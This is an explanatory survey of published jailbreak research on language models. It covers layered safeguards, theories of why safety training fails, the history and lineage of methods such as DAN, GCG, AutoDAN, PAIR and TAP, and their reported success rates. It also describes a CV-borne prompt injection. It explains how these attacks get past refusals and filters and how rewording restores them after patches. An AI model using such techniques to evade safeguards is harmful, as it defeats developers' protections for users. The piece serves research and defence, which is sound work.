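# Published jailbreak methods for language models: where they came from and how well their success is evidenced

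## What safety training and filters do, and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a language model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Users began sharing ways round these refusals on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a research literature followed. By May 2026, *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covered 272 studies of attacks, defences and test sets. Its title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in computer security. Many attack methods borrow from earlier ones, and the usual measure of a method is its success rate. Judging either the borrowing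 or the rates requires some understanding of the safeguards.

### The layers around a model

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. This base model has no settled habit of refusing. In safety training, the developer then gives the model written refusals to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and rewards the kinds of response that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This greatly reduces harmful answers to plain requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 330 harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of them, and the safety-trained version to none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were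 85.4 and 2.1 per cent.

Safety training makes a model less likely to give a harmful answer, but the capability can remain. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, therefore describes attackers as trying to recover or re-enable it. This is one reason developers put further safeguards around the model.

When a user asks a chatbot how to break into a house, a fully protected system first passes the request through an input filter. Some input filters compute surface statistics, such as how improbable the wording is. Others are classifiers, separate models that sort prompts according to a policy. Both kinds check only the prompt, so they can miss a request whose purpose becomes clear only in the answer, or one that builds up over several messages.

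The request then goes to the model, preceded by a system prompt, which contains the application developer's standing instructions. Safety training should make the model refuse a harmful request, but it may fail if the request takes a form unlike anything in the training data. If the model answers, an output classifier screens the response on its way to the user. Because the classifier checks the response itself, it can catch harmful content even when the request looked innocent. It can still miss harmful content in an unfamiliar form, and it can pass several answers that are harmless individually but harmful when the user combines them.

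Providers also monitor accounts over a longer timescale, keeping logs and looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can reveal it early. An attacker who succeeds on the first try leaves little for the provider to find. Research on jailbreaks has paid less attention to monitoring than to the other layers. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another survey in the same format, sorts defences into input filters, system prompts, fine-tuning, interventions while the model generates text, and output filters, but doesn't include account monitoring. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the provider's filters or logs, which leaves safety training as the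 only obstacle.

Developers stack layers in the hope that what one misses another will catch. How much this buys them depends on whether the layers miss the same things. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the share of inputs that get past two layers as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer lets through by itself and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If two filters each miss one attack in ten and fail independently (ρ = 0), one attack in a hundred gets past both. If ρ is 0.5, between five and six do.

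Their experiment put seven safeguards around two open models from 2023 and attacked each safeguard separately. Any two safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests. This overlap was statistically indistinguishable from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, and much of it arose because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence. (The formula's ρ is slightly different, since it concerns two layers facing an identical input.) Most of the protection came from one safeguard, a classifier on prompts and responses, which cut the success rate of one attack from 74 per cent to 3. A second kind of attack still succeeded against it 19 per cent of the time. The full stack wrongly refused 83 per cent of harmless test prompts, since each layer adds its own false alarms. These percentages come from old, small models and single-message attacks,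 so they can't be applied to current commercial systems, but the protection any stack gives depends on how often its layers fail on the same requests.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, start from a prompt P that asks for something the model has learned to refuse. A jailbreak attack is then an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by submitting a modified prompt P′. Xu and colleagues write the same idea as a procedure. The attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful prompt, the model M responds to the result, and the attack succeeds if

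Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true.

Most of the field's vocabulary can be defined in terms of this line. P is the base request, the harmful request before it is transformed. M is the target model, which in a deployed system includes its filters. The judge is the person, rule, or other model that decides whether the response counts as a success. Its second argument is the base request because success depends on whether the attacker got what they originally wanted, and the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

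The definition assumes that the model refuses the plain request. If the model would answer it anyway, an attack has not bypassed a refusal. Wei and colleagues therefore limited the larger of their two test sets to prompts that neither of their two main target models would answer when asked directly.

Papers differ on whether fine-tuning can count as jailbreaking. Xu and colleagues count only attacks made through prompts, while Qi and colleagues also use the term when further training removes a model's refusals. NIST uses a separate term for that, "fine-tuning circumvention".

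How much a successful jailbreak means depends on several conditions, including the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's parameters and the gradients computed from them, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as any customer does. Intermediate access, such as also seeing token probabilities, is called grey-box. White-box methods matter for closed commercial models too, because an attack developed on an open model sometimes also works on a closed one, which is known as transfer.

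Jailbreak methods also differ in persistence. The attempt budget is the number of responses an attack may draw for one base request. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that nearly always refuses may still comply if asked often enough. A static method stays the same throughout, while an adaptive one changes in response to the target's behavior. Methods differ in reach as well. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, though studies set the threshold differently, while a narrow one works only for particular requests or circumstances. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying for developers because an attacker who finds one doesn't have to start over with each new question.

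### Prompt injection is a different problem

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's restrictions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never use the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows the instruction instead of just assessing the document. Here the user is the one deceived. Safety training against harmful requests would not block the instruction, because approving a CV is not forbidden.

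Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data as one run of text and predict what comes next. Programmers have prevented SQL injection, an older attack, by having databases keep the two apart. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it lacks this separation, and expects that developers may only ever be able to reduce the risk.

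In a January 2024 note, the software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection (Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", meaning one by the system's primary user, intended to circumvent restrictions on outputs. It reserves indirect prompt injection for attacks through outside material such as documents and web pages. One incident can still involve both, when text planted in a web page contains a jailbreak.

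### Why safety training fails

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and the field still uses them. One is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can be written so that refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or continuing the text implausibly, and the model sometimes complies instead.

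Their other explanation, mismatched generalization, is that pre-training covers a much larger and much more varied range of text than safety training does. The model therefore understands requests in forms it never saw refused during training, and it responds to them as it would to any other request.

Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on all 32 prompts from the developers' own safety tests, and on over 96 per cent of all prompts tried. The targets included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were leading models that spring but have long since been superseded. An attack can work for reasons other than the one its inventor had in mind, so the success rate is weak support for the explanations. The control tests are better evidence. When the experimenters altered the element that supposedly put the objectives in conflict, the effect on GPT-4 disappeared. For mismatched generalization, the experimenters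 had to infer what the safety training had left out, and they called that explanation likely.

Hong and colleagues later reported a finding consistent with this, that a low success rate in their tests sometimes meant the model had failed to carry out the disguised request at all. A model too weak to understand a disguise has some accidental protection because of that weakness, and loses it as the model improves. Wei and colleagues had similarly concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem unless the safety mechanisms became as sophisticated as the models.

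Qi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that safety training can be shallow, mainly changing the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. When they made the base model, which had no safety training, start its replies with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to as low as 2.1 per cent. They also compared the probabilities the two models assigned to each successive token of a harmful answer, and found that these differed sharply at the start and much less further on.

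Little in safety training teaches a model to refuse after it has begun to comply. People who write example refusals do not start by complying and then switch to refusing, so the model is seldom trained on that switch. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once these reliably open with a refusal, the model rarely produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so they are rarely penalized.

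In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason why safety training mainly changes a response's opening words. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict how it will continue. If the model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε beyond some position, the gradient of its predictions, through which training adjusts the model, is smaller than a constant times √(2ε) at every later position. When ε is small, training therefore changes little after the opening words. But in their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose steeply and then levelled off around one half, where the bound rules nothing out, so they claim only a "soft" version of the effect. They also doubt that this shallowness is the whole problem, because the tendency to continue in the same vein operates throughout a response.

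NIST and defence papers such as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still use the two categories from 2023 to sort attacks. This shows that the categories are useful, but it doesn't establish that they are the true causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and considers the specific reasons for failure still insufficiently understood.

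*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) comes closer to testing this by applying several kinds of safety training to each of three open base models. With the training prompts held fixed, adding written reasoning about why a request was harmful or safe cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 34.3 to 6.7 per cent on one test set. This suggests that what the model learns to do with the training prompts matters, as well as which prompts are covered. On a second set, of jailbreaks further from the training data, the same change lowered the rate only from 47.8 to 45.3 per cent, which is about what mismatched generalization would predict. A third method, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, had the lowest rate on the second set (21.8 per cent), but its training data was assembled differently, and the resulting model refused about a third of the harmless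 prompts designed to look suspicious.

Three papers qualify the shallow account. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful response goes on, the model's internal state can show increasingly clear signs of the harm, even while the harmful text continues. This suggests that the shallow part is the link between recognising harm and stopping. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a form of training whose effect spreads over a stretch of assessment before the model decides whether to answer, so shallowness is not inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds the evidence compatible with the shallow account in selected models, but warns against concluding that training after pre-training affects only style.

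The measurements by Qi, Lyu and Nguyen and their colleagues all come from open models, because the work requires access that commercial developers do not give to outsiders. These models have seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Whether refusals in the largest closed models are as shallow is still unknown.

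## How to tell whether one method descends from another

A jailbreak method descends from an earlier one if its author took an identifiable element from it, such as a passage of text, a search procedure or a way of framing the request. Resemblance alone does not establish descent, because people who probe the same model can find the same weakness independently, and their methods may then look alike. This matters when counting methods, because copies of one prompt amount to a single discovery, while many independent discoveries of the same weakness suggest that it is easy to find.

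Bayes' rule offers a way to weigh the two explanations. For any piece of evidence E,

P(descent | E) / P(no descent | E) = [P(descent) / P(no descent)] × [P(E | descent) / P(E | no descent)].

The last factor is large only if E would be unlikely had the later author worked independently. Many people would think of asking a chatbot to play a character, so sharing this idea is almost no evidence of borrowing. But if two prompts contain the same odd misspelling in the middle of a long paragraph, they almost certainly have a common source. These probabilities usually can't be quantified for jailbreaks, but comparing them still helps in judging the evidence.

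### Statements, citations and code

The best evidence is usually an author's own statement that a method builds on an earlier one. Authors know where their ideas came from and gain little by crediting a source they didn't use. But they may omit sources, and someone who adapts an anonymous forum post may have nobody to credit, so a missing credit is weak evidence that a method is original. The statement also has to specify what came from the earlier method, such as a particular search step, rather than mention only general inspiration.

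A citation shows that the author knew of the earlier work by the time of publication, but authors cite for many reasons. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) cites the 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues as the main source of its test prompts, and again as an example of a study that used human judges. Only the first citation shows that the later paper took something from the earlier one. Counting citations would miss this difference, so someone has to read the sentence around each one.

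Shared code can show exactly what a programmer copied, especially if it includes a mistake or an arbitrary choice that a second programmer would be unlikely to repeat. But much of the code in any attack only sends prompts to a model and records the replies. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average reuse of 82.5 per cent, which measures how far its rebuilt attacks rely on such common code, not ancestry. Most academic methods have public code to compare. Xu and colleagues' 2026 survey lists 34 attacks, only six of them without it. Prompts that users post on forums generally have no code, so their wording is the main evidence.

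### Shared wording

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord chat groups, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The team counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying largely on users' tags. As a check, three people separately labelled a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly.

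To find variants of the same prompt, the team compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. They then used the Louvain algorithm to find groups of prompts with many links inside each group and few between groups.

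Shen and colleagues ended up with 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities lasted 42 days and involved two user accounts, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. The most widely spread community, which the team named "Basic", contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. DAN stands for "do anything now", and the prompt asks ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules.

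This is good evidence of copying within a community. Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, and two people writing separately would be unlikely to share so much wording in texts that long. Account records also support descent. Twenty-eight accounts worked on jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. When people revise their own prompts, the new versions almost certainly descend from the old ones.

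The links show that two prompts share text, but not which came first or whether both copied a third. Two prompts in the same community may not resemble each other, because a chain of intermediate versions can connect them. The prompt most similar to all the others is not necessarily the ancestor. When the team chose prompts to represent each community in their tests, they picked the earliest and the most central separately.

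Length also affects the grouping. One common similarity score is

s = 1 − d/n,

where d is the Levenshtein distance and n is the length of the longer text. If the shorter text has length m, turning it into the longer one takes at least n − m insertions, so s can't exceed m/n. A prompt that copied a shorter one in full and then more than doubled its length would score below 0.5.

This could matter for Shen and colleagues' data. Prompts averaged 426 tokens in "Basic" and 934 in the next major community, "Advanced". If token counts are a fair guide to length, s for two prompts of these average lengths can be at most 0.46, even if the longer prompt contains all of the shorter one. With another common formula, the same pair could score up to 0.63. One community may therefore still have borrowed from another, even though the two are separate in the data.

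Jailbreak writers also have a practical reason to change the wording. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71 per cent of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Rewording a tenth of the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent. Later versions can therefore keep the original idea but little of its wording, so a low similarity score is weak evidence against descent.

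Comparing prompts by meaning instead of by characters avoids that problem, but it can't show whether a role-play jailbreak came from an earlier jailbreak or from a harmless role-play prompt. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a role in a game or story, which are much more numerous than jailbreaks.

### Order of appearance

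Dates can show that a prompt is too old to descend from another, but they can't show that anyone borrowed. In Shen and colleagues' data, the first prompt in the "Basic" community appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and Discord channels on February 9. Jailbreaks generally started on Reddit or Discord and tended to reach websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on either platform.

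Individual communities differed greatly from this average. One that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest this was because users had asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Two other communities appeared only on the website FlowGPT. From September 2023, websites supplied over three-quarters of the jailbreak prompts in the data. The study covered only six Discord servers, so earlier versions could have circulated elsewhere. The first sighting of a prompt shows that it existed by that date, but it may be much older.

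Dates in collections need even more care. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that users of JailbreakChat, a website for sharing jailbreaks, uploaded candidate prompts, which went online after a brief check. A prompt may have been uploaded long after it was written, or by someone who didn't write it.

Academic sources can mislead in the same way. Xu and colleagues' survey dates DAN to 2024, a year after Shen and colleagues saw its community on Reddit, probably because the survey uses the date of a paper about the prompt. Papers also often have separate dates for the preprint, revisions and conference publication. The first public version is the relevant one when judging descent.

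Success rates can't replace dates as evidence of which method came first. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) arranges the DAN prompts as a series of versions and reports more successes for the later ones, with the most recent succeeding in all 200 attempts. The study attributes the older versions' poor results to OpenAI having recognised and begun to block them, so the same pattern could appear even if every version had worked equally well when it was new.

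### Similarity inside the model

Researchers with access to a model can also compare jailbreaks by their effects on its activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. Ball and colleagues did this in 2024 with 25 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four open models. For each request they calculated

Δa = a(with jailbreak) − a(without jailbreak),

the change in activations at a middle layer, measured at the last token of the instruction. They did this for the types that worked best on each model. They then used principal component analysis, which reduces long lists of numbers to the few directions in which they vary most, to plot each prompt as a point.

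Prompts of the same type formed clear clusters. In the two Vicuna models, types with related content, such as those built around an evil character and those built around fiction, also lay close together. This second pattern was weaker in the other two models, Qwen and MPT.

The clusters don't show ancestry. Ball and colleagues had defined the types beforehand, and within most types the prompts consist of the same text wrapped around different requests, so their similar effects are unsurprising. GCG, an algorithm that uses a model's gradients to search for a string of seemingly meaningless tokens, produced strings that differed from request to request, yet these prompts clustered too. They all came from the same algorithm, but none descended from another.

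The broader groupings also depended on the model, but whether one author borrowed from another is a historical fact that can't differ between Vicuna and Qwen. Activations don't show when a method was written, so even a perfect cluster wouldn't show who borrowed from whom. Ball and colleagues warn that jailbreaks with similar meanings need not work through similar processes, and that those with dissimilar meanings might.

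Research on internet memes has run into a similar difficulty. *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019) describes an attempt to infer a family tree for memes from a measure of distance between groups of images. The resulting tree arranged 525 groups of frog memes into four large branches, but some groups were close on this measure even though their representative images looked different. A clustering algorithm can draw a tree from any table of distances, whether or not the items share a history.

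Ball and colleagues' other experiments are more informative because they provide evidence of convergence. They averaged Δa over many requests to get a "jailbreak vector" for each type of jailbreak, then subtracted one type's vector from a model's activations while it processed jailbreaks of various types that had previously succeeded. Whichever type's vector they subtracted, at most 14 per cent of those jailbreaks still worked on average, compared with 57 to 71 per cent when they subtracted a random vector of the same size. The GCG vector stopped every jailbreak in the test on all three models where they tried it, including jailbreaks people had written in ordinary language.

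In the conference version, which has the same title, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) leave the cluster plot out of the main text and add controls. The jailbreak vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They were much less similar to a vector for happiness and to one for translation into Italian, which had failed as a jailbreak.

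The team also tested whether the overlap arises because jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. When they removed the component for this signal from the vectors, subtraction became less effective. The share of jailbreaks that still succeeded rose from 2 to 48 per cent on the larger Vicuna model but barely changed on MPT, so the harmfulness signal doesn't account for everything the types have in common. Subtraction also lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge by up to 16 percentage points, which makes the near-perfect results on that model harder to interpret.

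A string found by gradient search and a role-play written by a person can affect the same model in partly the same way. Neither method has to descend from the other, because their shared target is enough to explain the resemblance. Copying and convergence can also occur together. *Claudini* (2026) traced the lineage of attack algorithms written by AI agents and found mostly recombination and tuning of existing parts, although two agents arrived at the same idea independently.

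### Why names and categories mislead

In 2023, Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues separately published methods named AutoDAN. A reader who knows only the name could mistake the two for versions of one method, or attribute the results of one to the other. Xu and colleagues list only one AutoDAN, as does *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, a web page that classifies attacks, so readers have to follow the reference to find out which method is listed. Xu and colleagues also list a later method, AutoDAN-Turbo, in a different category.

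The name DAN is also a poor guide to descent. Shen and colleagues separated prompts into communities by comparing their wording, yet "DAN" is among the ten most characteristic words in four of the eleven largest communities. Some of these prompts may have grown out of DAN and changed too much for the similarity score to link them, or their writers may have reused a famous name.

Survey categories can suggest relationships between methods that no one has established. For example, two surveys group the same methods differently. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by their dominant mechanism. *Jailbreak Taxonomy* uses six types, based on whether a method alters the original request and how it produces the altered version.

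| Method | General idea | Xu and colleagues | *Jailbreak Taxonomy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a string of tokens using the model's gradients | Log-probability | Feedback |
| AutoDAN | Searches automatically, starting from existing jailbreaks | Log-probability | Heuristic |
| PAIR and TAP | Use another language model to refine prompts | Language model | Feedback |
| GPTFuzzer | Varies ready-made prompts | Template | Heuristic |

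Xu and colleagues group AutoDAN with GCG because both use signals from inside the model. *Jailbreak Taxonomy* groups AutoDAN with GPTFuzzer, and GCG with PAIR and TAP. If these categories showed descent, AutoDAN would have two different sets of close relatives. Both schemes are reasonable, but they classify methods by what they do, which doesn't show what earlier work each method drew on.

One column in *Jailbreak Taxonomy* is relevant to descent because it records whether a method needs existing jailbreak prompts to start from. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer need them, while GCG, PAIR and TAP don't. A method that starts from existing prompts borrows from them by design, but a historian would still need to find out which prompts its author used.

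Hybrid methods don't fit neatly into a scheme that gives each method one place. Hong and colleagues assign every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. Fang and colleagues classify attacks separately by how they search for prompts and by how those prompts disguise the request. Both schemes describe a hybrid's parts more fully, but neither traces where those parts came from. Showing those sources fully requires a network rather than a conventional family tree, because a hybrid may take its search procedure from one paper and its starting text from another, and a tree's branches never rejoin.

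Agreement between taxonomies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their compilers borrow from one another. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) built its seven families by merging earlier classifications and refining them with 1,364 conversations in which students tried to attack an Italian language model. It also records which older labels correspond to its own, matching its family of impersonation and fictional scenarios, for example, with "cognitive hacking", "pretending" and "virtualization" in three earlier schemes. These cross-references help a reader recognise one technique under several names, but they trace the history of the labels, which may differ from the history of the techniques.

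### A record of one link

A claim that one method descends from another is easier to check when it lists separately each element the later method may have taken from the earlier one. The link between the original DAN prompt and the variants that followed it in 2023 is an example.

| Element inherited | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The name DAN and the character free of the usual rules | Shen and colleagues found both across the "Basic" community; *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* presents the prompts as successive versions | High |
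| Passages of text | The original and its close variants fall in one community by edit distance, and variants appeared elsewhere about a month after its first prompt | High that the authors copied within the family; moderate that they copied the original directly |
| The general idea of role-play | The original and the variants all use it, but so do many ordinary prompts | Low |

The second row has two ratings because a later author could have copied an intermediate version without seeing the original. A dated post in which the author named the version they had revised would show which one they used. An unusual error that a variant shared with only one earlier version would be almost conclusive evidence.

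## Where the main families of methods came from

People made the variants of DAN largely by copying, but most methods in the research literature have more mixed origins. The main families came from six lines of work. Some of these began before there were chatbots to jailbreak, and people had already combined ideas from several of them by the end of 2023.

### Role-play prompts from forums

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 17 attacks on nine models, traces jailbreaking back to prompts that users wrote and shared online, of which DAN is the best known. Researchers soon began to build on those prompts. GPTFuzzer (2023) makes altered copies of hand-written jailbreaks and tests them. Its developers took the procedure from AFL, a program that looks for bugs in other software by feeding it mutated inputs, as Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Jailbreaking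 and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. MasterKey (2023) starts from existing jailbreaks and trains a language model to write new ones.

The evidence for these links is strong because both methods need existing jailbreaks as seeds. Chu and colleagues also report that the seeded methods' results varied across models much as those of the hand-written prompts did. This is weaker evidence because the pattern partly reflects how hard each model is to attack. GCG and PAIR, which don't start from existing jailbreaks, also did worse on Llama 3 than on Vicuna, an earlier open model.

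Used on their own, the old prompts still work on some models but not on others. Chu and colleagues tested AIM, a role-play prompt that was among the three with the most votes on JailbreakChat. It succeeded on 99 per cent of forbidden questions with Vicuna and on all of them with DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the test. It never succeeded with Llama 3, although that model gave answers judged harmful to 39 per cent of the same questions when asked plainly. Adding the jailbreak made Llama 3 refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. Chu and colleagues suspect that such models have in effect learned to recognise prompts of this kind.

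The ideas in the forum prompts have outlasted their wording. Most of the attacks that Xu and colleagues surveyed up to 2025 still relied on strategies devised by people, and their prompts tended to reuse a few fixed patterns.

### Automated search for input text

In 2013 and 2014, researchers working mainly on image recognition showed that a change too small for a person to see could make a model misclassify a picture. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG and traced it back to this work, stating where each component came from. This makes GCG's origins the best documented of the six.

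The image attacks relied on gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the model's output. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but text can only change by swapping one token for another, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate of a swap's effect. HotFlip (2017), an attack on text classifiers, made the swap with the best estimated effect. AutoPrompt (2020) used the estimates to draw up a shortlist, then ran the model on the candidates and kept the best. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) also tests a shortlist, but it considers swaps at every position in the string it is adjusting, while AutoPrompt chooses one position and looks for a better token there.

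This change made a large difference with the same amount of computation per step, although Zou and colleagues call it "seemingly minor". GCG got Vicuna to produce a prescribed harmful text word for word in 88 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent for AutoPrompt. Two other search methods, PEZ and GBDA, never succeeded. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a survey of 43 jailbreak methods by Zhou, Sun and Meng, lists AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA together as forerunners of jailbreaking. Only AutoPrompt is strictly an ancestor of GCG, since Zou and colleagues used the other two for comparison.

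Universal triggers (2019) are less closely related to GCG. These were strings that caused errors or offensive text across many inputs, and some that worked on one version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. GCG was also meant to produce strings that work across many inputs and on more than one model. But Zou and colleagues discuss the triggers as related work and do not name them as the source of any component, so the evidence of borrowing is only moderate.

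The goal of GCG's search came from the forum line. Let x be the whole prompt, including the string under adjustment, and let y\* be an opening in which the model agrees to the request. The search tries to minimise

L(x) = −log p(y\* | x),

which means making agreement as probable as possible. Zou and colleagues credit this target to hand-written jailbreaks, citing Wei and colleagues, and to an earlier attack on models that accept images. They say that all the main elements of GCG had existed in similar forms and that careful combination made them work. Some of the strings the search produced even contained readable fragments that asked for such an opening. The algorithm had rediscovered a trick that people already used, which is convergence of the kind that Ball and colleagues later observed inside models.

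The parts of the attack were already available, but Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had built it earlier because previous researchers had mostly wanted to fool text classifiers, and fooling a classifier with gibberish proves little about it. Language models had also only recently become capable enough for their harmful answers to be worth extracting.

Zou and colleagues drew attention in July 2023 with the claim that strings developed on small open models also worked on commercial ones. The paper's introduction lists success rates of up to 84 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 per cent for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1 per cent for Claude. The two GPT models differed widely in the detailed results. When the attack could try several strings for each request, it succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 but only about half the time on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues also suggested that GPT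 models might be unusually exposed because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its imitators.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) soon disputed how far the claim held. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they tried strings of this type on 13 open models and found that transfer between models was inconsistent. Models trained on human preferences were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the search ran on the model itself, while models trained only on example answers were highly susceptible. On the susceptible models, most strings also worked on new kinds of harmful request, so the dispute is mainly about transfer between models. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), which calls GCG "foundational", reports that some GCG strings generalise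 across requests far better than others.

Many later methods explicitly build on GCG. AmpleGCG and Faster-GCG are named after it, and IRIS (2025) adds a penalty on refusals to the search, a penalty its developers could use with either GCG or AutoDAN. In 2026, the AI agents in *Claudini* were still recombining parts of these methods.

Two different methods named AutoDAN appeared in 2023, both designed to produce readable text instead of the gibberish that GCG produces. Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN starts from hand-written jailbreaks and generates variants with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the most successful ones. According to Peng and colleagues, its developers claimed that its attacks were stronger and transferred better than those of the methods they compared it with, and that they could pass filters that look for improbable wording. Its starting text comes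 from the jailbreaks shared on forums, and the evidence for this origin is as good as it is for GPTFuzzer. Peng and colleagues classify it as a gradient-based method, even though they describe a genetic algorithm.

That label would suit the other AutoDAN better. Zhu and colleagues titled their paper *Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, which places their method closer to GCG. Both methods rely on gradients, which makes borrowing likely but doesn't establish it, because gradients had been in use since HotFlip.

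### One model used to test another

In 2016, users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft took it offline. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this failure in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* to argue that human testers miss too much. To automate red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), they had one language model write questions for a second and used a classifier to find offensive replies.

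Perez and colleagues had a language model write half a million questions for a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot, without showing the model any examples of questions that had worked. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 per cent. The researchers then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each question that drew an offensive reply, and the rate rose above 40 per cent. But 78 per cent of the new questions contained the word "invisible", so the training had mostly produced variations on one theme that worked.

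Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on conversations in which paid testers had tried to provoke a chatbot, so their automated approach depended on the human work it was meant to supplement. They also relate it to HotFlip and universal triggers, mainly to contrast them. Those methods often produce arbitrary or unintelligible text, and many require access to a model's internals, whereas Perez and colleagues used a language model to write fluent questions and needed only the chatbot's replies. The chatbot gave offensive answers to ordinary questions, with no refusal to get past, so the study was not about jailbreaking in the present sense.

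PAIR, which appeared in October 2023, uses an attacking model to rewrite a forbidden request and revise it based on the target's replies. Its developers claimed that it often needed fewer than 20 queries, whereas GCG required access to a model's gradients and a long search. TAP followed in December 2023. It explores several lines of revision at once and drops the unpromising ones.

PAIR plausibly builds on the 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, but the evidence for this is weak. Both methods use an attacker, a target and a judge, but only PAIR revises its prompt within a single attack to get an answer to a request the target refuses. Peng and colleagues name social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access) as PAIR's inspiration, and Chu and colleagues cite the 2022 paper only when they discuss safety training. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*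 (2024) treats models trained to generate test questions as a separate line from jailbreak methods. Two teams could also easily have reached the three-part design independently, since it is obvious once language models can write well.

TAP has a closer relation to PAIR. It came two months later and kept the same division of work, which makes direct borrowing likely.

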